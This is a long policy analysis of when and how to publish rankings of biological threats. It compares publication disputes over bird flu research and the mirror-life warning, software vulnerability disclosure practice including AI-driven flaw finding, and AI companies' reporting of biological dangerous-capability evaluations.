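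The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. It can leave out information that might compromise national security, the security of research, business secrets or people's privacy. Institutions must also avoid releasing such information. Read literally, their duty could cover a threat ranking that a university writes, although the drafters were probably thinking of laboratory work. The policy does not define what would compromise national security, so a cautious university lawyer might withhold a lot.

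It is too early to judge the policy by its results. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspect projects on hold until agencies had written their own guidance. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

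### The warning about mirror organisms

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 had to decide whether to publicise something that nobody could yet build. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that these bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

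The authors accepted that publication would draw attention to a potentially destructive technology, and they did not think publicity was always the right response to a threat. In this case they were mainly worried about well-meaning scientists. Some researchers already hoped to create mirror life, several funders had supported work towards it, and they would probably have continued if nobody had objected. A malicious group was unlikely to succeed alone, because creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Such a group would need legitimate researchers to develop the difficult parts first. A public warning could persuade those researchers not to do so and, as with WHO's list of diseases, would reach people whom private briefings would miss.

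The group's 38 members included immunologists, ecologists, biosecurity specialists and people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria. Most had started out sceptical of the danger, and they asked other experts for evidence against their conclusions. One member, Relman, had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012. His part in the 2024 article is consistent with that vote, because he thought the 2012 paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus, while the later one warned about an organism that nobody knew how to make.

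Other scientists thought the alarm was premature or exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expected mirror bacteria to compete poorly with ordinary ones. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compared the warning to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". He feared that regulators would overreact and stifle useful research. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for bridging the opposing views. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes his plea to distinguish work on mirror-image molecules, which might speed up drug discovery, from hypothetical organisms in the distant future.

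Adamala and colleagues made much the same distinction and recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. But two members of the group later conceded in Think Global Health that it was unclear where the rules should draw the line, so Zhu had some reason to worry. Ellington and Zhu were concerned that the warning could harm legitimate research, a risk that a reviewer who thinks only about attackers would miss.

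After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the group in a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The two members also wrote that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. A footnote in the 2026 policy later listed the creation of mirror organisms under the outcome of making a biological agent more harmful. The footnote gives no reason and does not mention the warning, so it is not evidence that the warning led to the inclusion of mirror organisms.

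### A review procedure for rankings

Reviewers should see a ranking before its authors finish drafting it. The bird flu board received complete papers that two journals were waiting to publish, and Relman described the timing as "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". During drafting, reviewers can ask the authors to describe a capability more broadly or drop a reference. Once the text is complete, they may have to black out a passage, and the redaction can attract attention. An agency can name the reviewers when it commissions the ranking and give them the list of entries before anyone writes the scenarios.

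The reviewers should have different kinds of expertise. The flu researchers who dominated the Geneva meeting favoured publishing both papers, whereas the more varied board split over one of them. The two groups did not see exactly the same evidence, so expertise may not explain the whole difference, but people are likely to value the kind of research they do for a living. The reviewers of a threat ranking should include someone who understands the technology, someone who has studied real attackers and someone who would have to act on the results, such as a hospital planner.

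At least some of these people should not depend on the commissioning agency for money. NIH had funded the bird flu research, managed the board and paid for many of its members' own projects. Michael Imperiale, who later chaired the 2018 committee, admitted that the risk of offending NIH had crossed his mind before he voted to publish both papers. He said he had followed his conscience, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". But even without a real threat, reviewers can feel some pressure when the agency funds their work.

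Reviewers who disagree with the decision should put their reasons on record. Because the board published the minority's reasons, we know that members disagreed about how dangerous the virus was and how useful the data would be. Further experiments might settle the first question. The 12 to 6 vote alone would not have shown what the disagreement was about. However, publishing the dissent also revealed which paper six experts considered most open to misuse, shortly before that paper came out. For a ranking, the agency could keep the full dissent on file and publish only the vote and the general reasons.

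The review process should also allow appeals. The bird flu researchers effectively got an unplanned appeal when they presented new information in Geneva and NIH reopened the case. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the result, wrote that the presentations in March had been one-sided and designed to favour publication. The board's director disputed this. The 2026 policy describes no appeal for a scientist whose project the review body rejects, although agencies could add one.

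Both supporters and opponents of release should be able to appeal a decision about a ranking. A hospital might need a passage the agency has withheld, and a scientist might think an entry is too dangerous to release. The scientist's appeal has to come before publication, and it needs a deadline, such as the 90 days in the 2026 policy. Otherwise, an opponent could block a ranking by prolonging the argument.

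#### Where the comparison fails

The bird flu board argued mostly about whether a reader could repeat the work. Arturo Casadevall, one of its members, had supported redaction because he did not want "to put a recipe out there". The board had little reason to consider whether publication would influence which weapon an attacker chose, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta and anyone interested knew that such a virus was possible. A threat ranking contains no experimental method, so reviewers who asked only whether a ranking was immediately enabling would approve almost every one and overlook its effect on an attacker's choice of weapon.

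Even at its most cautious, the board wanted the journals to publish the papers' conclusions. A ranking consists largely of conclusions, so the dispute offers little support for keeping a whole ranking secret.

The mirror-life warning is a closer match, since it was also a judgement about what to worry about. But it was meant chiefly for scientists who might have created the danger by accident and would stop once they understood it. That reasoning applies to a few entries on a typical ranking, but not to one on re-creating a known virus as a weapon, because the people most likely to do that already know it is dangerous.

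## Deciding when to release: evidence from software flaws

A ranking that passes review still needs a release date. Biologists have little practice planning one, because the argument over publication usually starts when a manuscript is finished and a journal is waiting to print it. People who find software flaws decide when to disclose them every day, and attacks on software happen often enough to be counted.

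Researchers who find a software flaw follow one of two conventions. Full disclosure means telling everyone about the flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix it, usually the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and telling the public once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Full disclosure lets users protect themselves immediately, for example by switching off the faulty feature, and it embarrasses a slow company into acting. But attackers also learn about the flaw while many users can do nothing about it.

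Coordination needs a deadline because a company could otherwise keep a flaw secret for ever by never fixing it. The best-known deadline is the 90 days allowed by Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. According to Security Magazine, the team said in 2020 that 97.7% of the flaws it reported were fixed in time. A company that knows publication is coming has a clear reason to hurry, though this figure doesn't prove that the deadline led to faster fixes.

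From 2021, if a company fixed a flaw by the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the fix. In July 2025, it announced a trial in which it would also name the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). This early notice is a small attention hazard because it shows attackers which product is worth examining. It is also the closest software equivalent to publishing a ranking's items without the reasons for their ranking.

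### What attackers do after disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) is the fullest comparison of the two conventions, though it is more than ten years old. It compared attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws that had gone through coordination, which the paper calls limited disclosure. It used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion-detection systems, which monitor networks for signs of attack.

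Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and exposed more of the firms to them. But the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. Attackers abandon a flaw once it stops working, so the two authors infer in their summary for LSE Business Review that full disclosure also made defenders act faster. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

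However, the same number of attacks can cause different amounts of damage. An alert may record a failed attempt. Attempts are more likely to succeed before users have a fix, so the same number of attempts could do more harm under full disclosure. Firms that run intrusion-detection systems also probably fix their software faster than schools or small charities do. The authors warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm.

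Full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may concentrate on busy periods, when defenders are stretched. An agency could therefore avoid publishing a threat ranking in the middle of an epidemic, when hospital staff are too busy to read it.

Waiting for a fix also has a drawback, because releasing the fix can itself prompt attacks. An even older study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch and public flaws with one. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. After allowing for the passage of time, the study found that patching a flaw people already knew about reduced attacks, although the number then gradually rose again. Patching a secret flaw caused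 a spike in attacks. The likely reason is that the patch revealed the flaw, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

A restricted threat ranking could leak in a similar way. If a government suddenly buys a million doses of one antitoxin, anyone who reads the contract can guess which threat it ranks highly. An agency that briefs hospitals privately should expect some of the briefing to become public once the hospitals act on it.

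#### Newer measurements

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, summarise several other attempts to measure attackers' timing. In an older one, Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. This is compatible with the steady total in the 2015 study, because that study compared two ways of making flaws public, not public flaws with secret ones. Secrecy did not protect the people attacked before disclosure, who had no warning to act on.

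Attackers have since become faster. Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and reported an average time to exploit of five days.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own measurement, from November 2026, helps explain why the 2015 comparison is hard to repeat with public data. They examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and could date the public disclosure for 98% of them, but a fix for only 15.7%. They found no date for the private report to the company for any of the flaws, so nobody could use these records to compare long and short periods of private warning.

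Even the attack dates are doubtful, because most of them are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside bulk listings and pairs of dates they couldn't put in order, which left 366 flaws. For 59 of these, the first evidence of a fix came a median of 7.6 days after the first evidence of an attack. An agency that briefs people about a threat ranking could spare later researchers this trouble by recording whom it told and when, and releasing the dates afterwards.

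### Public lists of dangerous flaws

Computer security already has public threat rankings, and defenders depend on them because they can't fix every flaw at once. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 93,450 new entries in the main public register of flaws between January and early November 2026 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

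Three tools help defenders choose which flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published since November 2021, lists flaws that attackers have already tried to exploit.

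A severity score is closest to the National Academies' 2018 ranking, which judged, without evidence about real attackers, what an attack could do and how well defenders could cope. CISA's catalogue is safer to publish than either, because at least some attackers already know about each flaw it lists. Makers of threat rankings could also borrow its entry rule. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, explains that a flaw is added only if it has an official identifier, there is evidence of attempted attacks, and a remedy is available. The last condition keeps CISA from publicising dangers that nobody can do anything about.

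Federal agencies have to act on the catalogue. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive that combines four factors: whether a flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to patch flaws with the most dangerous combinations and no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. So the government now relies less on a ranking of how bad an attack could be and more on evidence about what attackers do. Nobody can make the same change for engineered pathogens, because there have been too few attacks to learn from.

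#### Whether criminals use the catalogue as a guide

Publishing the catalogue could still help criminals who did not already know about a flaw it lists. Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, used 28% of the catalogue's flaws in attacks in 2024, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks and sells the results. GreyNoise concluded that the groups were tracking the catalogue (SC Media, *CISA vulnerabilities catalog monitored by ransomware gangs*).

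The percentage doesn't establish that criminals use the catalogue to choose their targets. Because CISA lists only flaws that are already under attack, the catalogue would overlap with criminals' choices even if no criminal read it. SC Media notes that CISA added some flaws after mass attacks. An attack within about a week of a listing is also weak evidence, because the same earlier discovery could have led to both.

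Later data from GreyNoise are less persuasive than they first appear. The catalogue has a column showing whether CISA knows of a flaw's use in ransomware, and GreyNoise compared daily copies to see when that column changed. During 2025, 59 entries went from "unknown" to "known", between 1 and 1,353 days after CISA had listed them. These delays would suggest that gangs were picking flaws from the list if the dates showed when gangs began using them. But many of the dates probably show when CISA updated its records. Fourteen of the 59 entries changed on a single day, 12 May, including one for an Adobe flaw numbered in 2008, and gangs are unlikely to have started using all 14 that day. GreyNoise was also promoting an alert service for these changes.

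A better test would compare attacks on a flaw before and after CISA lists it with attacks on similar flaws not yet listed. Some criminals surely read the catalogue, because it is free and much shorter than the full register. Every entry comes with a remedy, which limits the harm if people apply it.

#### How fast people fix listed flaws

Edwards found that organisations fixed half of the listed flaws within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. His employer, Bitsight, scans the internet for weaknesses and sells the results to companies, so it benefits if companies take such lists seriously. The scans covered only about a fifth of the listed flaws.

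Listing may not have caused the difference, because a flaw under attack also gets press coverage and warnings from its maker. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that, in the same study, organisations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times faster when the flaws were critical, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Perhaps listing speeds up fixes mainly when organisations already have other reasons to worry.

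The effect of a binding order is clearer. On average, organisations fixed only 40% of the flaws in CISA's public catalogue by its deadlines, but federal agencies, which must meet those deadlines, were 63% more likely to do so than other organisations. Agencies may differ from companies in other ways, but the gap suggests that a duty to act gets more flaws fixed on time than publication alone.

Other evidence also gives little reason to expect that quick publication alone will make defenders respond quickly. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that critical flaws were reaching the public faster, about 33 days after an identifier was reserved for them in 2024, but the median time to fix one was still 1,668 days. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that the median time to patch rose in Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, from 32 days the year before. Tenable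 supplied some of the data and sells tools for managing flaws. The figures range from a month to more than four years because the studies cover different flaws and organisations, so comparisons within a study are more informative than the durations themselves.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026, AI models began finding software flaws much faster than people could fix them. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

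By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws in the open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The table covers open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and fixes come from a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026) that quoted Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come directly from the dashboard (2026).

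| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Reported but not known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog roughly tripled. The first column may overstate the number of real flaws because it includes everything the model flagged. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% of those as real, but they had not checked about 30,000 others.

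Repairs went much faster where one organisation controlled the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool with a weaker model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

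#### Disputes over the count

VulnCheck called the results "a staggering failure". It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, although the dashboard showed 629 for the same date. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, argued that part of the criticism was based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers, and pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products don't appear in either count.

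Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. The roughly 1,650 duplicates that VulnCheck cited are therefore not evidence that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. VulnCheck also found that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly registered flaws it credits to Anthropic. That might mean the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

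Unreviewed warnings also create work for the people who receive them. In October Anthropic offered maintainers a free scanner that sends them findings directly, because its own reviewers couldn't keep up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws and that six were minor. The other nine were awaiting assessment. An agency that briefs hospitals on half-checked threats would likewise leave them to work out which ones are real.

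The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but changing a single word of the description would change the hash. When Anthropic later releases the description, readers can check that it is the same one Anthropic had when it published the hash.

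An agency could do the same with a restricted ranking. If an attack happened five years later, the hash would show whether the agency had put that threat near the top, but not whether its reasons were good.

#### Looser sharing and shorter deadlines

At first, Glasswing's partners had to keep their findings within the programme. According to an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew, the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements. Anthropic relaxed the rules in mid-May. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that partners could now tell other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, if they followed the norms of coordinated disclosure.

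The change made sense because different organisations often run the same code, and a bank that had promised confidentiality could not warn a hospital with the same flaw. Critics still complained that only 40 to 50 organisations got an early view. An agency that shares a ranking privately will face both problems, but it can at least settle the first by agreeing with its readers in advance which warnings they may pass on.

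The deadlines then began to shrink. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and would shorten that period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic (2026), in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, cut its own period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both gave the same main reason, which was that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it can no longer be relied on to stay secret for three months.

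They disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity changes how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to discover it. She is right about discovery, but the expected harm from a delay depends on both the damage and the likelihood of discovery. When maintainers have thousands of reports and can't fix them all, it seems sensible to press them hardest to fix the worst flaws. Companies had warned Project Zero that too strict a deadline would push its reports ahead of more severe ones from elsewhere.

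Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about how long to withhold details once a patch is out. Project Zero dropped its extra 30-day wait because attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. Project Zero's reason applies less to threat rankings, which usually come with no patch for an attacker to analyze.

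A deadline also loses its effect if nobody expects it to hold. Anthropic admitted that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. That may have protected users, but it showed maintainers that the date could move. But some companies told Project Zero that vendors might stop trying if a deadline were impossible to meet, which is one reason Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps.

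### A timing rule for threat rankings

This experience supports setting a publication date for a threat ranking, briefing those who can act on it, and then publishing. Suppose one entry depends on a gap in the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders, and a few companies could close that gap within weeks. The agency would send them the entry with its reasons and tell them that it will publish in 90 days. It should choose the date before the first briefing because, once briefed, any company that would rather not pay for the work can gain by asking for more time.

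The agency also needs rules for changing the date. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress and asks for them. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline shrinks to seven days, and a maintainer who is working on a fix may get seven more. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Under equivalent rules for the ranking, the agency would give a short extension to a company that has nearly finished, publish early after a leak or an attempted attack, and call the regulator when a company ignores the briefing.

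The length of the wait should depend on how long the remedy takes and how soon attackers are likely to learn of the threat anyway. Rankings can probably be withheld for longer than software flaws. An AI model can list frightening possibilities on request, but it can't work out which gap a government judges to be worst. A long wait does, however, raise the risk of a leak, because every organisation briefed has more time to make a mistake.

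#### Threats with no patch

The 90-day rule fails when nobody can fix the problem in that time. No one is responsible for fixing weaknesses in the human immune system, and no single company is responsible for preventing someone from rebuilding a known virus. Doctors, vaccine makers, DNA-synthesis companies and health ministries could each do part of the work, but the slowest part may take years. After 90 days, the agency would publish a threat that was almost as dangerous as when it sent out the briefings.

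Organizations that publish software flaws also face this problem, but they treat it as an exception. CISA leaves flaws that have no remedy out of its catalogue. Anthropic negotiates a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in shared technical standards, and Project Zero made exceptions for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. In a ranking of biological threats, such exceptions could easily outnumber the entries that follow the rule.

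For these entries, the agency could be required to decide by a set date whether to publish. If it withheld an entry, it would have to give its reviewers written reasons and set the next date. This is a much weaker constraint than a fixed publication date, because the agency could renew its reasons indefinitely, but it would stop officials from keeping an entry secret simply because nobody had looked at it again.

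Sometimes there is no reason to delay publication. Any researcher who read the warning about mirror bacteria could stop working towards them the same day, so no separate fix had to be ready before the warning was published.

Most rankings will mix these cases. A single release date for the whole document would either hold back warnings that people could use now or expose threats that nobody can yet counter. The agency can give each entry its own date instead, although readers who see eleven entries out of twelve will wonder about the missing one.

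## What AI companies publish about dangerous-capability tests

For each new model, many AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, and then decide how much of the results to publish. For biological weapons, there are three main kinds of test. A benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

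Test results can serve as a threat ranking of models because someone who wanted help with a virus, for example, could use them to choose which model to ask. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives SecureBio's scores for two OpenAI models, 35% for o1 and 44% for the later o3.

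Test results can also rank the ways a model could be misused. If they show that a model is good at troubleshooting laboratory work but bad at planning, readers learn which part of an attack it would help with. The National Academies' 2018 ranking covered broad capabilities that an attacker would still have to acquire, whereas these results cover specific products, some of which anyone can open in a browser.

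A high score doesn't establish uplift, though. Ho and Berg think a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is hard to interpret because benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed rules for reporting biological safety tests of AI models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has a public tier, a tier for trusted networks (such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers) and a private tier. The paper also marks items that the Forum would move to another tier if the test result were worrying.

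| Tier | Item | Recommendation | Depends on result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State what the test was meant to find out | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the field, and the sub-field only in general terms | No |
| Public | High-level methods | Describe the kind of test and its content | No |
| Public | Methods of public benchmarks | Report in full | No |
| Public | Participants | Describe their expertise and experience with the model | No |
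| Public | Models tested | Name them, without drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Give harmless ones | Yes |
| Public | Analysis method | Explain how the numbers came about | Yes |
| Public | Key findings | Summarise accuracy and the level of risk | Yes |
| Public | Results of public benchmarks | Report in full | No |
| Public | Limitations | Admit weaknesses such as small samples | No |
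| Trusted networks | Full threat models | Share, but keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Share sensitive or proprietary details of the design | No |
| Trusted networks | Detailed interpretation | Share what the results imply for risk | Yes |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements | Share how testers improved the model's performance | Yes |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities | Tell only those who need to act | Yes |
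| Private | Training data | Withhold data that improved biological scores | No |
| Private | Private datasets | Give only to developers, evaluators or security officials who need them | No |

The Forum wants companies to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is harmless. This default is cautious, and it also suits companies that don't want to help their competitors. The brief lists both misuse and commercial concerns as reasons to keep training data private, so when that data is missing, readers can't tell which reason applied.

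A vulnerability can leave the private tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. This is coordinated disclosure with a much longer deadline than software researchers' 90 days, which they have been shortening. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether companies should publish model enhancements. Many thought they should, because a score means little if nobody knows how hard the testers tried. The Forum suggests publishing something less specific, such as the number of hours the testers spent.

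### When a short report is a warning

Some experts told the Forum that a company should publish more when it claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and releasing them is less risky. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Both parts of this rule are sensible, but readers who know the rule can infer from a short report that the model crossed the threshold.

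Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 models have crossed the threshold, and that companies write short reports for 18 of those 20 and for 8 of the 80 safe models. Of the 26 models with short reports, 18 are dangerous, so a reader who sees a short report should raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 69%. If companies wrote short reports for 40 of the safe models instead of 8, out of haste or commercial caution, the chance would be only 31%. If they withheld the same details whatever the result, readers could learn nothing about the danger from a report's length.

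Under the Forum's guidelines, a company would normally publish the overall level of risk, so a reader who has been told that the risk is high learns little more from how brief the rest of the report is. Omitting single items is a bigger problem. If a company usually reports on several branches of biology and leaves one out, an attacker can tell from the gap where the model did well. In a footnote, the Forum allows companies to hide the sub-field based on the results, which would create this kind of gap.

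A company can avoid this problem by choosing the format before running the tests. It could decide, for example, never to publish scores by sub-field. Outsiders would lose some harmless detail about safe models, which seems acceptable. The same precaution would help an agency that publishes a threat ranking every year, since readers will compare each edition with the last.

In practice, a company's silence is harder to interpret than in the example. Ho and Berg looked at eight companies in June 2025 and found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. OpenAI's biological section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than its sections for earlier models. Readers could not tell whether this reflected worse results, less testing or less time to write.

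### The STREAM standard and the scores

A fixed checklist makes it easier to notice what a company's test report leaves out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It grades how well a company reports a test, regardless of how good the test is.

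| Category | What a report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat the test relates to; the results that would rule danger in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions; how the authors wrote and checked the grading criteria; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed; for a grading model, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
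| Elicitation | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; how testers drew out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | For a human comparison, who took part, how they scored and how testers got their best work; otherwise, the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
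| Interpretation | The overall conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; predictions for future models; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

STREAM and the Forum's tiers conflict in places. The Forum would share enhancement methods and detailed interpretation only with trusted networks, while STREAM calls for both in a public report. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a company omit sensitive details from the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The public still couldn't check the details, but would know that someone outside the company had seen them.

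Reed and colleagues then scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist has 28 entries, but some are alternatives to each other, and the results count 23. Each figure below is how many of the applicable criteria a report met at least partly for one benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
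|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

A report that combined the best practices from all three reports would have met eight of the 23 criteria fully and another eight partly. None of the three met the remaining seven, even partly. These included providing an example question, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

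The scorers had helped write the standard, so they were hardly neutral about its importance, but they sent their judgements to the companies and considered the objections. They chose three of the more detailed reports available at the time and thought reporting was improving, so the scores are a poor guide to what companies publish in late 2026.

#### Omissions that protected nobody

Some of the missing items could be hazardous to publish. A test question about a weapon might name a dangerous virus, and a full account of elicitation could help someone get better performance from the model. But a company can redact the virus's name, as OpenAI did in an earlier publication, and under the scoring rules it could have earned credit for details it withheld by having a third party vouch for them.

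Google DeepMind's omission of human scores is harder to excuse. The company compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. The Forum itself thinks that publishing human scores is unlikely to add to the risk, and the missing comparison is the one that would have worried readers most.

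The choice of test version can also hide progress between models. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks a single answer. On the version SecureBio recommends, which was published after OpenAI's report, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Ho and Berg had similar trouble with tests that companies had designed themselves. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, comparing them with people who had only the internet and scored 25% on average. One of its danger thresholds was a fivefold improvement, which would be a score of 125%. Perhaps scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range. It hadn't published the marking scheme either, which may really have been dangerous to release, but the range could hardly have helped anyone build a weapon. Readers of the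 Department of Homeland Security's ranking had the same difficulty with its hidden constant.

Ho and Berg concluded that outsiders could not tell what most of the unpublished tests measured, how their designers had chosen the thresholds, or whether testers had tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities. Outsiders also could not compare companies, because one company's test was rarely run on another company's model. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since the published evidence couldn't rule out the danger.

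### Naming models

The Forum's advice on naming models is not quite consistent. It supports naming a model if the results couldn't significantly increase biological risk, or if the model is already public, because outside experts can then help fix the problem. Elsewhere in the same brief, it advises against publishing which model has a vulnerability that could significantly increase the risk, and it makes no exception for public models. A tester who finds a serious weakness in a popular chatbot could therefore cite the brief to justify either naming the model or withholding its name. Some outside testers have left the models unnamed.

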